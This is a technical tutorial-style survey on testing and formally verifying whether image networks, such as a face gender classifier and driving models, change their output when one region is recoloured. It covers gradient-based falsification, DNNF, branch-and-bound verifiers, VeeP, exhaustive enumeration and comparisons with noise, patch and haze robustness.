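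A tester who plans to use both a falsifier and a verifier can write the prefix with A and u from the start, because gradient searches also work on affine layers and ReLUs.

### Checking the prefix

A mistake in the prefix can make a tool prove a property of the wrong images. The first check is to set A to 0, along with u in the affine version, and compare the output with the seed image. The two should match apart from rounding differences, and N should give both the same scores. Duong and colleagues ran a similar test on VeriS, checking that z = 0 left the input unchanged and z = 1 applied the full edit.

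This check catches errors such as swapping colour channels or failing to convert pixel values. Many networks take as input each pixel value minus an average, divided by a measure of spread. In one of Shriver and colleagues' examples, which uses small pictures of clothing, the average is 0.2860 and the spread is 0.3530, so a black pixel enters the network as about −0.81. If the prefix output 0 for that pixel instead, the network would receive a dark grey pixel with a brightness of 0.286.

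The tester can't detect a misplaced mask by setting A to 0, because the edit then changes no pixels. They should also set A to its maximum, compare the result with the output of an ordinary image-editing program, and confirm that no pixel outside R has changed. In the four-pixel example, A = 0.5 and t = 1 should give (0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8).

Counterexamples need a similar check. DNNV runs the network on each one to confirm the violation. For a prefix, the tester should also save P(p) as an ordinary image, with values rounded to 256 levels, and run the original network N on it. If rounding returns the label to normal, the violation depends on colour differences too small for the image file to store.

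## Searching for violations: the skin-colour and hair-colour study

Toledo and colleagues searched for violations through their colour prefix with three *adversarial attacks*, which are search methods that alter an input until the network fails. They used the fast gradient method, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent.

### Following the gradient back to the colour

All three attacks try to reduce the *margin* m, which is the score of the seed image's label minus the score of the other label. The label changes when m drops below zero. An attack on pixels calculates gᵢ, the rate at which m changes with pixel i, and moves each pixel accordingly. With a prefix, the software carries the calculation back through the recolouring formula to the settings. For a grey image with intensity A and target colour t, this gives

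∂m/∂t = A × (sum of gᵢ over R)

∂m/∂A = sum of (t − x₀ᵢ) gᵢ over R

Pixels outside the region don't appear because the edit doesn't change them. The attack takes a step that should lower m, then *clips* the settings by moving any that are outside their permitted range back to the nearest limit, so every image it tries is a permitted recolouring.

The earlier four-pixel image with two hair pixels, (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7), has label A, which scores x₃ + x₄ against 2(x₁ + x₂) for label B. Recolouring the hair gives

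m = 0.5 + A − 4At

where A can range from 0 to 0.5 and t from 0 to 1. Violations exist, since A = 0.5 and t = 1 give a margin of −1.

The fast gradient method takes one large step, using only the sign of each gradient. At A = 0.25 and t = 0.2, the signs mean that A should fall and t should rise. Moving each by half its range gives A = 0 and t = 0.7. But A = 0 means no recolouring, so the attack returns to the seed image, where m is 0.5.

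The basic iterative method takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. With steps of a tenth of each range, it finds a violation from the same starting point:

| Step | A | t | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.7 | −0.22 |

After the first step the target colour is light enough that a stronger tint lowers the margin, so A starts to rise.

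This method can also get stuck. At A = 0 the colour has no effect on the image, so ∂m/∂t is zero. If t also starts at 0, each step lowers A below 0 and clipping returns it to 0. Some ink settings also produce zero gradients, such as full black ink, where changing the cyan, magenta or yellow does not change the colour. Projected gradient descent takes the same kind of small steps from a random starting point, so repeated runs can succeed where one fails.

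### How DNNF prepares a property for these attacks

Adversarial attacks search for a change of label, but an entity-level property may concern a steering angle. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer introduced DNNF to solve this problem in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*. Like DNNV, DNNF adds layers after the network so that any violation appears as a change of label.

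Suppose a network steers at 2 degrees on the seed image, and the property requires the angle S to stay between 1 and 3 whatever the colour of the car ahead. A violation means that S < 1 or S > 3, and DNNF turns each case into a separate problem. For S > 3, the added layers compute two scores:

no violation: ReLU(3 − S)

violation: 0

When the steering angle S is 2.4, the "no violation" score is 0.6 higher than the other score. Once S passes 3, both scores are 0, which DNNF counts as a violation. An attack that lowers the "no violation" score therefore pushes S towards 3.

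If a violation requires several conditions at once, the first score is a sum with one ReLU term for each condition. Shriver and colleagues give the example of a drone that must steer within 5 degrees of straight ahead whenever its estimated probability of collision, P, is at most 0.1. If S is the steering angle in degrees, the score for a violation to one side is ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S), which reaches zero only when P is at most 0.1 and S is at least 5.

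DNNF also adds a first layer that converts numbers between 0 and 1 into the permitted range of each input, so the attack can use one step size for all of them. The version in the paper only accepts constraints that give each input its own fixed range. It can therefore take the four inks and the intensity directly, but the affine form of the recolouring also requires u ≤ A and would need the extra ReLU that builds this condition into the prefix.

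DNNF is still in use. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses it to run the same three attacks and a fourth, DeepFool.

Shriver and colleagues provide some evidence that combining attacks finds more violations. On 100 problems about driving networks, the basic iterative method found 74 violations, projected gradient descent 73 and the fast gradient method 69. All the falsifiers together found 82, while the verifiers found 33.

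Random search may also be worth adding when there is a colour prefix, because the prefix has only five inputs. TensorFuzz, which generates inputs at random, found more violations than any other falsifier on a set of aircraft-control networks with five inputs, though it found none on those driving networks, which have 30,000. Ten levels each of red, green, blue and intensity make only 10,000 images, so a tester could try them all.

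### What the 2023 study found

Toledo and colleagues tested a ResNet34, a common 34-layer image classifier, which came with the FairFace collection of face photographs already trained to classify gender. They selected 8,417 high-quality FairFace photographs and generated two properties for each. The first required the predicted gender to stay the same when the face changed colour within a range of skin tones, and the second required it to stay the same when the hair changed to any colour.

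The study ran the fast gradient and basic iterative methods once per property, because rerunning either method gives the same result. It ran projected gradient descent repeatedly for five minutes. If the five minutes applied to each property, the unsuccessful searches alone took about 1,300 hours of computing.

The attacks found violations of 437 face properties (5.19 per cent) and 502 hair properties (5.97 per cent as printed, though 502 out of 8,417 is 5.96). The paper doesn't report how many photographs had both violations, so the number with at least one could be between 502 and 939, or 6 to 11 per cent.

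Each violation is an actual image that the network classifies differently from the original photograph. In the examples Toledo and colleagues show, the masks look accurate and the new skin tones look natural. These examples are enough to refute the claim that the classifier's output never depends on the colour of the masked regions.

The percentages are lower bounds on how often the encoded properties fail, because the attacks may have missed violations and nobody ran a verifier on the cases where they found none. Realistic changes of hair or skin colour could alter the answer less often than these percentages suggest, since some of the counterexamples may involve faulty masks or implausible colours.

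The higher figure for hair also doesn't show that the classifier relies more on hair than on skin, because the attacks could try far more colours on hair, including green. The paper reports no baseline for changes to the whole image or the background, so it can't show whether either region is unusually important.

The results don't measure racial bias, because the paper doesn't break them down by the person's race or report whether darker skin pushed the answer towards "male" or "female". The total could be the same whether the classifier failed equally often for every group or almost entirely for one.

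### Sorting the counterexamples

A small share of bad masks can account for a large share of the violations, because a falsifier keeps only the images that break the network. Suppose 5 per cent of masks are badly wrong and 40 per cent of those photographs yield a violation, compared with 3 per cent of the others. The overall violation rate would be under 5 per cent, but about two in five violations would come from bad masks. Checking a random sample of all 8,417 masks would therefore understate the problem, so a tester should inspect the mask of every counterexample.

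The prefix can't alter pixels outside the mask, but image-editing software can. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compared 368 edited images with the originals and found that in 37 of them, more of the change was outside the requested mask than inside it. A tester using such software should subtract the seed image from the edited one to see which pixels changed.

The next check is whether the edited image is plausible. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026), human reviewers accepted only 70 of 100 automatically recoloured objects in varied photographs, even after seven rounds of fixes. Of the 30 failures, 16 had no visible change of colour, seven didn't look like the named object, and seven were in scenes with an unlabelled duplicate of the object. Headshots are probably easier to recolour. If an invisible change alters a label, the violation is still real, but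 it shows sensitivity to small pixel changes and is only weak evidence about the effect of hair colour.

Reviewers need written criteria and shouldn't know the network's output. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used photographs edited to change a person's apparent sex, and gave its reviewers a list of nine features to check, including facial hair, jawline and hairline. For hair colour, it would make sense to count natural colours, common dyes and everything else separately. Green hair would then stay in the results without inflating the figure for ordinary changes.

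The tester should then rerun the network with small changes to the edit, such as growing or shrinking the mask by a pixel or two, softening its edge or shifting the colour slightly. If the label changes at only one exact setting, the network may be reacting to the mask's outline or to a narrow quirk in its scores. A violation that persists across most nearby settings is better evidence of sensitivity to the colour. Recording the smallest intensity that changes the label also helps. In the four-pixel example, white hair changes the label once A passes 0.167, well below the limit of 0.5.

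A comparison with another region can show whether the effect is specific to the entity. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) made such a comparison on 210 FairFace photographs. The study tested four *scorers*, networks that rate image quality and help select training data for image generators. Xu made the skin lighter or darker by up to 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale. Two of the scorers clearly penalised changes in both directions.

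Xu then applied the same shifts to everything except the skin. The penalty was 0.81 times the skin penalty for one scorer and 1.22 times for the other, and neither ratio differed significantly from 1. The penalty apparently came from departing from the original photograph, not from changing the skin in particular. Without this comparison, the study could easily have reported the penalty as an effect of skin tone.

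For the gender classifier, the comparison region, such as a wall, should have about the same area as the hair, since changing more pixels by the same amount makes a stronger edit. The colour range and search time should also match, because comparing the most damaging hair colour found in five minutes with one random wall colour would exaggerate the importance of hair. If recolouring the wall changes the label just as often, the hair violations are still failures, but they reflect a general fragility to recolouring.

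Finally, the tester should record how confident the network was on the seed image. If it gave "female" a probability of 52 per cent, almost any edit might change the answer. A changed answer is much more surprising if the original probability was 99 per cent. The tester should also report how many violations remain after each check, with separate counts for confident and uncertain seed images, so that readers can decide which ones matter.

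### Later tests that edit one attribute

Most later studies choose their edits in advance instead of searching for the most damaging one. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the apparent race and gender of people in photographs taken at work. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed an object's colour, material, size or position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) made edits such as turning a green traffic light red or adding a pedestrian.

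| Study | Material | Networks tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo and colleagues | 8,417 face photographs | One gender classifier | Label changed for 437 face and 502 hair properties |
| Xu | 210 face photographs, six lightness shifts each | Four image scorers | Two clearly penalised both lighter and darker skin |
| Chen and colleagues | 48 photographs, ten versions of each | Five vision-language models | Men favoured when judging income, women when judging safety |
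| Yin and colleagues | Photographs with one prominent object | 13 segmentation models | Average accuracy fell from 83.2 to 80.5 for colour and 60.0 for material |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* | 615 edits from 1,000 driving scenes | A driving planner | Planned path shortened or braked in examples with a new reason to stop |

Fixed edits can reveal the direction of an effect, which the 2023 search didn't report. Chen and colleagues showed each model two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which person appeared to earn more. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, more often chose the male version. The edits changed several facial features at once, and sometimes the hairstyle or accessories, so the effect can't be attributed to skin colour alone. An automatic editor made the changes, and quality checks found the intended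 race and gender in 97.9 per cent of cases.

Generated faces can give misleading results even when the edit is precise. One of Xu's scorers seemed to give much higher scores for darker skin on artificial faces, but on real photographs it gave higher scores for lighter skin, and the difference was much smaller. The 2023 study avoided this problem by starting from real photographs.

Yin and colleagues also found that passing the images through their editing software without changing any attribute lowered average accuracy from 84.4 to 83.2, so they used the lower figure as the baseline. A colour prefix doesn't need this correction, because an intensity of zero returns the original image.

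Recolouring lowered the segmentation models' scores by less than three points on average, while changing the material lowered them by 23. This suggests that a colour-only check could miss much larger weaknesses, although a new material can also change an object so much that its original label may no longer be correct.

The real losses may be even larger. To remove badly generated areas, Yin and colleagues ran a segmentation model on the edited images and excluded pixels where its error was more than twice the usual level for that class. Some of those pixels were probably genuine failures. Sorting counterexamples carries the same risk, so researchers should not discard an image simply because a network does badly on it.

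Automatic recolouring of vehicles also produces many unusable images. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) generated 14,040 images with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and kept 6,028 after quality control. It aimed to identify vehicle colours, so it doesn't show whether colour affects driving.

The driving edits in the table change the correct answer. A planner should stop when a green light turns red, so a changed path is a success. These edits complement a car-colour test, because a planner that ignored the camera would pass the colour test.

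*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a related design. It removes the object that a driving model gives as its reason for acting, then reruns the model to see whether its explanation and path change. It reports the path change relative to the change caused by blanking the camera image. A car-colour test could use the same scale, since a 20-centimetre shift means more in a planner that barely responds to its camera than in one that responds strongly.

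A gradient search on a real driving system requires more preparation than the face study did. In *Finding Property Violations through Network Falsification*, von Stein and Elbaum (2022) adapted DNNF to the network in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The network had four inputs and DNNF could handle only one, so they added code to hold the other three fixed. The two main extensions took about 80 hours of work.

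Their search used noise over the whole image, and in one case the noise moved a predicted lane line by 1.118 metres when the property allowed 0.925. The same code could support a vehicle-colour test, but the prefix would have to recolour the vehicle consistently in the two consecutive camera frames in the image input. Toledo and colleagues list this as something their framework can't yet do.

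## Proving that no violation exists

The attacks in the 2023 study left 7,980 face properties and 7,915 hair properties undecided, and settling them requires a verifier. Most verifiers start with bound propagation, which computes limits on the network's output. If those limits are too loose to decide the property, the verifier divides the problem into smaller parts and tries again.

### From colour limits to score limits

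Suppose a prefix lightens one hair pixel according to x = 0.2 + 0.6t, with t between 0 and 1. The tested network has two ReLUs,

h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − x)

and it keeps its label as long as the score s = 0.4 − h₁ − h₂ is positive.

The simplest calculation gives each value a separate range. The pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.3, and the score is at least 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.2. Because this bound is negative, the result is "unknown". In fact, h₁ is large only when the pixel is light and h₂ only when it is dark, so the lowest possible score is 0.1 and the label never changes.

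Straight-line bounds take this into account. If a ReLU's input v can run from a negative limit l to a positive limit u, then

ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

In this example, that gives h₁ ≤ 0.5(x − 0.2) and h₂ ≤ 0.5(0.8 − x). Adding the two inequalities cancels x and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.3, so the score is at least 0.1 and the property holds.

The line is exact at both ends of the range and too high in between. For an input v between −w and w, the error is greatest at v = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the line gives w/2. Doubling the range of colours therefore roughly doubles the error at such a ReLU. A ReLU whose input never changes sign adds no error, because its graph is straight over that range.

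This gets worse in deeper networks because errors in one layer widen the input ranges of the next, so more of its ReLUs appear able to change sign and need their own loose lines. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that incomplete verifiers tend to fail more often as networks get deeper or input sets get larger.

### Cutting the parameter range

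*Branch and bound* starts with the whole problem and splits it in two whenever the bounds are inconclusive. In the example, splitting t at 0.5 is enough for a proof, even with separate ranges. In the lower half, the pixel stays at or below 0.5, so h₁ is always 0 and the score is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. In the upper half, h₂ is always 0, so the score is again at least 0.1.

A verifier can also cut at a ReLU by treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases. With n undecided ReLUs, there can be 2ⁿ combinations. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with network size. The order of the cuts matters a great deal in practice. *Learning to Split* trains a policy to choose them, and the policy solved more problems than the rules built into the verifier Marabou. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration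 for Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead adapts which sub-problem the verifier examines next.

An entity-level check with a prefix can do better by splitting the range of one colour setting. Each split narrows the range of every pixel in the region, which can fix many ReLUs as active or inactive at once. As the pieces shrink, the bounds approach the network's actual outputs, so enough splits will prove any property that holds with some margin. This approach is infeasible for a norm ball on a 224 by 224 colour photograph, where halving the range of every pixel value once gives 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes.

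The number of parameters still matters. Ten divisions of each give 100 cells for two parameters but 100,000 for five. The affine forms of the recolouring do better than the ink version, partly because they have fewer inputs and partly because the condition u ≤ A rules out many cells altogether. If each cell took one second, the times would be:

| Prefix inputs | Cells | Cells to check | One photograph | All 8,417 photographs |
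|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity and position between two skin tones | 100 | 55 | 55 seconds | 5 days |
| Intensity and one input each for red, green and blue | 10,000 | 3,025 | 50 minutes | 295 days |
| Intensity and four inks | 100,000 | 100,000 | 28 hours | 27 years |

A graphics processor can check many cells in parallel, and branch and bound divides only the cells whose bounds are too loose. But a deep network may need far more than ten divisions.

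### VeeP: learning how far to step

Splitting into equal pieces wastes time where larger pieces could have been verified, while branch and bound wastes time attempting pieces that are too large to verify. VeeP, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen presented in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022), is designed to predict the right size.

VeeP works along the range of a parameter such as hue, using an existing verifier to prove that one stretch at a time contains no violation. After each attempt, it records the time taken and the lower bound on the margin between the correct label and its nearest rival. It fits one curve to predict how that bound falls as the stretch gets longer, and another to predict how much of the range the verifier will certify per second. Among the stretch lengths it predicts the verifier can prove, it then chooses the one with the most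 range certified per second.

In one example, a photograph was to be brightened by up to 0.2. VeeP began with fixed stretches of 0.0001 and 0.001, then predicted a length of 0.0028 for the third. The verifier proved the third stretch with a margin bound of 0.01, compared with 1.38 for the second, so the predicted length was close to the longest that would have worked. At that length, the whole range takes about 70 stretches.

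The main experiment covered changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, usually with a 90-minute limit. VeeP certified on average 96 per cent of the certifiable range in 29 minutes. Of the earlier splitting methods, branch and bound averaged 74 per cent in 54 minutes, and equal divisions 73 per cent in 62 minutes. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen took the end of the certifiable range to be the smallest change that flipped the label in a grid search. A finer search might have found a smaller change, so VeeP may have come even closer to the true limit.

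Verifying a second parameter took much more computation. For a small residual network on CIFAR-10, VeeP certified the full brightness range in 8 minutes on one graphics processor. Verifying brightness and contrast together took 73 minutes on eight processors, and VeeP certified 96 per cent of the range. The implementation handles at most two features, and every edit in the experiments changes the whole image.

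Verifying larger networks was also slow. On AlexNet, an image classifier that takes 224 by 224 pixel photographs, VeeP certified 93 per cent of the lightness range in 162 minutes on eight processors, while branch and bound certified 3 per cent in three hours. At 162 minutes each, 8,417 photographs would take about two and a half years.

Later work has saved time in other ways. Cohen and colleagues' method for rotations is so fast with equal stretches that predicting the best stretch may be hardly necessary on small networks. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's tool, BaVerLy, groups images that the network processes similarly and verifies each group together from an intermediate layer onwards. On average, this cut a 13-hour analysis to 5 hours. They tested it on norm balls, with small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the same idea might suit a study that checks one property across thousands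 of faces.

### Testing every distinct image

Bounds are unnecessary if the edit can produce few enough different images to test them all. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so many slightly different settings of the edit produce the same file. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses this in a tool called VeriVis. The tool finds the settings at which the rounded image changes, picks one setting from each interval between them, and runs the network on all the resulting images. For a 299 by 299 image rotated by up to 2 degrees either way, 95,496 angles are enough.

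The same reasoning works for recolouring. If the edit mixes white into the hair at an intensity between 0 and 0.5, a pixel at level v rises by at most (255 − v)/2 levels, and its rounded value changes about that many times. Pixels that start at the same level change together, so adding up the changes for all 256 starting levels gives at most about 16,000 distinct images, however many pixels the hair covers. A computer that classifies 1,000 images a second could test them all in about 16 seconds.

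If all of those images keep their labels, the test proves the property for images stored at 256 levels. The proof requires that the tester find every point at which the rounded image changes, using the same rounding as the editing software, and that the network always give the same output for the same image. It applies to the network as it actually runs, including its rounding errors, which most verifiers ignore.

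The running time depends on the number of images and the speed of the network, not on whether a verifier can analyse its layers. Pei and colleagues used VeriVis to test 15 systems, including ResNet50, steering networks and commercial image-recognition services whose workings they couldn't see. On average, they verified the properties for 31.7 per cent of the test images. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as gradient-based methods.

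The number of images quickly becomes unmanageable as parameters are added. If the shade of grey can vary along with the intensity, the 16,000 points become about 33,000 lines on a plane, and each area between the lines can produce a different image. The limit is then roughly half a billion images, which would take six days to check at 1,000 a second. A norm ball with a radius of one brightness step contains about 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ images, since each of 150,528 values can go up, go down or stay the same.

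Testing ten levels each of red, green, blue and intensity would not prove that the continuous range contains no violation, because the settings in between produce other images. The tester can instead define the property over a finite set of settings and test every one. If the intensity is fixed, testing all 16.8 million target colours that an image file can represent would take under five hours per photograph.

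### Which networks are within reach

The most recent evidence on verifiers comes from the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor:

| Networks | What can vary | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road-scene generators with distance estimators, 0.5 to 68 million parameters | 5 inputs, over small ranges | 8 | 12 | 1 |
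| Residual networks for CIFAR-100, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | All 3,072 pixel values | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Seven-layer convolutional networks, problems chosen partly for difficulty | Every pixel value | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The larger CIFAR-100 network has almost the same design as ResNet-18. Its developers trained it using the kind of bounds that verifiers calculate, which makes proofs easier, but they left out of the benchmark any images whose robustness basic bound propagation could prove. SuperSimple, the competition's minimal baseline, found all 33 violations in this benchmark and proved nothing. Proving the remaining cases at this size requires splitting or other refinements.

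Training for verification lowers ordinary accuracy. Among the seven-layer networks, those trained on CIFAR-10 for a norm ball of radius 2/255 had ordinary accuracies of about 84 and 85 per cent, while those trained for 8/255 reached about 57 per cent. Even with such training, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts on these networks timed out after 1,000 seconds.

Layer types are less of an obstacle than they used to be. α,β-CROWN handles convolutions, residual connections, several kinds of pooling and transformer layers. Other tools support fewer layer types, and one entrant, Bright, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. The competition's two transformer image classifiers are tiny, with two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters, and they use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. Some of the road-scene networks also use transformer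 layers and are much larger, but they have only five inputs.

Competition results probably also overstate how well the tools would perform for a new user. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that participants chose their tools' settings themselves, before the organisers released the final test sets. Someone with a new colour prefix would have to find good settings without the participants' experience.

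The gender classifier in the 2023 study was a ResNet34. α,β-CROWN supports its layer types, and a colour prefix adds only a handful of inputs, but the network's size makes verification difficult. With 224 by 224 photographs, a ResNet34 contains about 3.6 million ReLUs, around six times the 600,000 neurons of VeeP's AlexNet. It is also deeper, and the study used it as supplied, presumably without training for verification. Brückner and Lomuscio's proofs for a ResNet18 are encouraging, but their edits had only one parameter.

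Neither VeeP's experiments nor the 2026 competition includes an entity-level proof for a network this large, and the 2023 study didn't attempt one. A proof over a narrow range of tints seems feasible, but covering the full range of hair colours with bound propagation may well take too long, at least without retraining the classifier. Enumeration is the more promising first experiment, as it could already settle a one-parameter version of the hair property for most or all of the 8,417 photographs.

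### Steering angles and detected objects

The output can also be a number, such as a steering angle. The earlier property, which requires an angle between 1 and 3 degrees, is easy to check once the verifier has bounds on the output. If the bounds for all permitted car colours are 1.4 and 2.7 degrees, the property holds, but bounds of 0.8 and 2.7 degrees would leave it undecided.

When the car ahead moves, the correct angle may change too, so a fixed range is too strict. A benchmark in the 2026 competition deals with a similar problem for an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway. It requires the output to stay close to a linear function of the inputs. In the car example, that function could be 2 + 0.5v for a car displaced by v. The older property format couldn't compare an output with an input, so the benchmark's developers added a connection that copies the inputs to the end of the network.

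Pei and colleagues set a looser requirement for classifiers by allowing the top label on an edited image to be any of the k most likely labels on the original. This makes sense for a photograph that a person could reasonably label in two ways.

Object detectors output boxes as well as labels, and the number of boxes can change. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of failure. The detector can miss a real object, give it the wrong class, or report an object that isn't there. A detected box matches a real one if their intersection over union exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. These definitions don't depend on how the image changes, so a tester can combine them with a recolouring instead of the norm balls that Elboher and colleagues use.

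For example, suppose the true box around a car is 10 pixels wide and 10 high, and recolouring the car can shift the detected box sideways by up to d pixels. The overlap is

10(10 − d) / 10(10 + d)

which stays above 0.5 as long as d is less than 3.33. If a verifier can prove that the shift never exceeds 3 pixels, that the size stays the same and that the label is still "car", the detector never loses the car.

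The competition includes a simplified version of the detector YOLO, which proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid squares. The property holds if at least one box still detects the same object with enough confidence. Proving this for a single box across the whole colour range is sufficient, but may be impossible if one box detects the car when it is white and another detects it when it is black. The verifier then has to split the colour range or consider several boxes together.

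### Reading the result

A "violated" result comes with a counterexample, but small numerical differences can still cause disputes. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be marked correct. From 2026, counterexamples must satisfy the input limits exactly. A tester should apply the same rule to colour settings and discard any counterexample with an intensity even slightly above the cap.

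If the verifier can't prove a stretch of 0.00001, VeeP stops and treats the stretch as containing a violation, even though it hasn't found a counterexample. This is a reasonable way to end a search, but the result for that stretch is still "unknown".

A "verified" result applies to the input set as encoded, including any mistakes in the mask, and is only as reliable as the tool. SobolBox, another entrant in 2026, samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds when the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. In the road-scene benchmark, it received two penalties but also credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool, because nobody had refuted them. A tester should find out whether "verified" means a proof or a search that found no violation, and rerun important cases with a second verifier.

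"Unknown" can mean that the tool ran out of time, that its bounds were too loose, or that it doesn't support part of the network. It doesn't mean that the property nearly failed. If a study proves 60 per cent of its properties, refutes 6 per cent and leaves 34 per cent unknown, the true failure rate is between 6 and 40 per cent.

Splitting the parameter range into cells makes an unknown result more useful, because the proofs for individual cells still hold. If a verifier proves the network robust on 52 of the 55 skin-tone cells, the network keeps its label for every colour in those 52, and the tester can run a falsifier on the other three.

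## How region edits compare with whole-image noise, patches and occlusions

A vision network may have to withstand more than the recolouring of an entity. Noise can affect every pixel, fog can fade the whole scene, and a lamp post can hide part of a road sign. Researchers call a hidden area an *occlusion*. A *patch* is a small area, such as a sticker, whose content an attacker chooses. Each kind of change defines its own set of edited images, and a proof about one set may not apply to another.

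| Change | Pixels that may change | Amount | Together or independently | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | All | Up to ε each | Independently | Whole image |
| Haze, contrast or blur | All | Set by one level | Together | Whole image |
| Recoloured entity | Those in R | Set by colour and intensity | Together | Known |
| Noise on one entity | Those in R | Up to ε each | Independently | Known |
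| One-colour occlusion | A rectangle | Replaced completely | Together | Unknown |
| Faint patch | A rectangle or a few blocks | Up to a limit | Independently | Unknown |
| Full patch | A rectangle | Any value | Independently | Unknown |
| Few-pixel change | Any k pixels | Any value | Independently | Unknown |

Verification takes more work when the location of a change is unknown, because each possible location is a separate problem. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, count 729 problems for a 2 by 2 patch on a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit. If any three pixels can change, there are about 80 million combinations. An entity-level check has one known region, so each photograph gives one problem.

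### When a result carries over

As with generous masks, a proof of robustness for one set of edited images also holds for any set inside it, and a counterexample in the smaller set is also a counterexample for the larger one. If neither set contains the other, a proof for one does not establish robustness for the other.

For the four-pixel image (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), a norm ball needs a radius of 0.4 to contain every permitted recolouring of the first two pixels, but this also allows the two background pixels to change by up to 0.4. A ball that size also contains a uniform grey image, so no classifier should be expected to pass.

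At smaller radii, neither set contains the other, so a network can pass either check and fail the other, as in the earlier hair-lightening example.

The pixels in a full patch can take any values, so if the patch is large enough to cover R, the patch model includes every recolouring of R. A patch proof would therefore cover colour changes to a small, distant road sign. It is less useful for hair, because a 50 by 50 patch covers only 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 photograph, less than the hair in many portraits, and a larger patch makes the proof harder.

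A one-colour occlusion uses the recolouring formula at full intensity. Toledo and colleagues capped the intensity to keep some texture, so their input sets exclude regions painted over in a solid new colour. Occlusions also never produce tinted hair with visible strands, so proving a network robust to one kind of edit does not prove it robust to the other.

A verifier can sometimes reuse a norm-ball proof for another set of images, even when the norm ball doesn't contain that set. Das and colleagues study a method that proves a property for a norm ball and records the range of each neuron at a middle layer. It then widens those ranges as far as it can while still proving that the later layers give the same label. If a later problem produces ranges at that layer that fit inside the widened ones, the verifier can stop at that layer.

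How often this works depends on the network. Das and colleagues tested it on problems in which selected pixels could take any value. The recorded ranges covered 98.6 per cent of the problems on a digit classifier trained to resist patches, making verification about twice as fast, but none on an ordinarily trained network for CIFAR-10 photographs. The method might also speed up entity-level proofs, at least on networks trained for verification, because splitting a colour range into cells likewise produces many similar problems about one photograph.

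### Haze, contrast and blur

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, check networks against changes that weather or a camera makes to the whole image. Their haze formula is the recolouring formula with the entire image as the region and a fixed fog colour c:

xᵢ = (1 − z) x₀ᵢ + z c, for every pixel i

The level z runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (solid fog). Their contrast formula makes dark pixels darker and light pixels lighter:

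xᵢ = (x₀ᵢ − 0.5z)/(1 − z), clipped to the range from 0 to 1

They also test blur. At z = 0.5, white haze turns the four-pixel image into (0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9), and the contrast change turns it into (0, 0.3, 0.7, 1).

Haze shrinks every difference in brightness by the same factor, so dark hair stays darker than a light wall until the haze hides both. Mixing white into the hair alone gives (0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8), which makes pixel 2 brighter than pixel 3, the neighbouring background. A network that relies on hair being darker than the wall would pass the haze check but could fail the recolouring. The two background pixels differ by 0.2, so a network that needs them to differ by at least 0.15 would fail once the haze passes 0.25. Recolouring the hair would not expose that failure, because it leaves the background unchanged.

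Paterson and colleagues look for the lowest level of haze that changes the label, in two ways. Testing tries one level at a time and repeatedly halves the interval in which the label appears to change. Formal verification uses Marabou to check every level from 0 up to a limit. They also used Marabou to find the smallest norm ball containing a failure. For two small traffic-sign networks, A and B, they report results for six images, including these four:

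| Image | Norm-ball radius, A | Norm-ball radius, B | Haze level, A | Haze level, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
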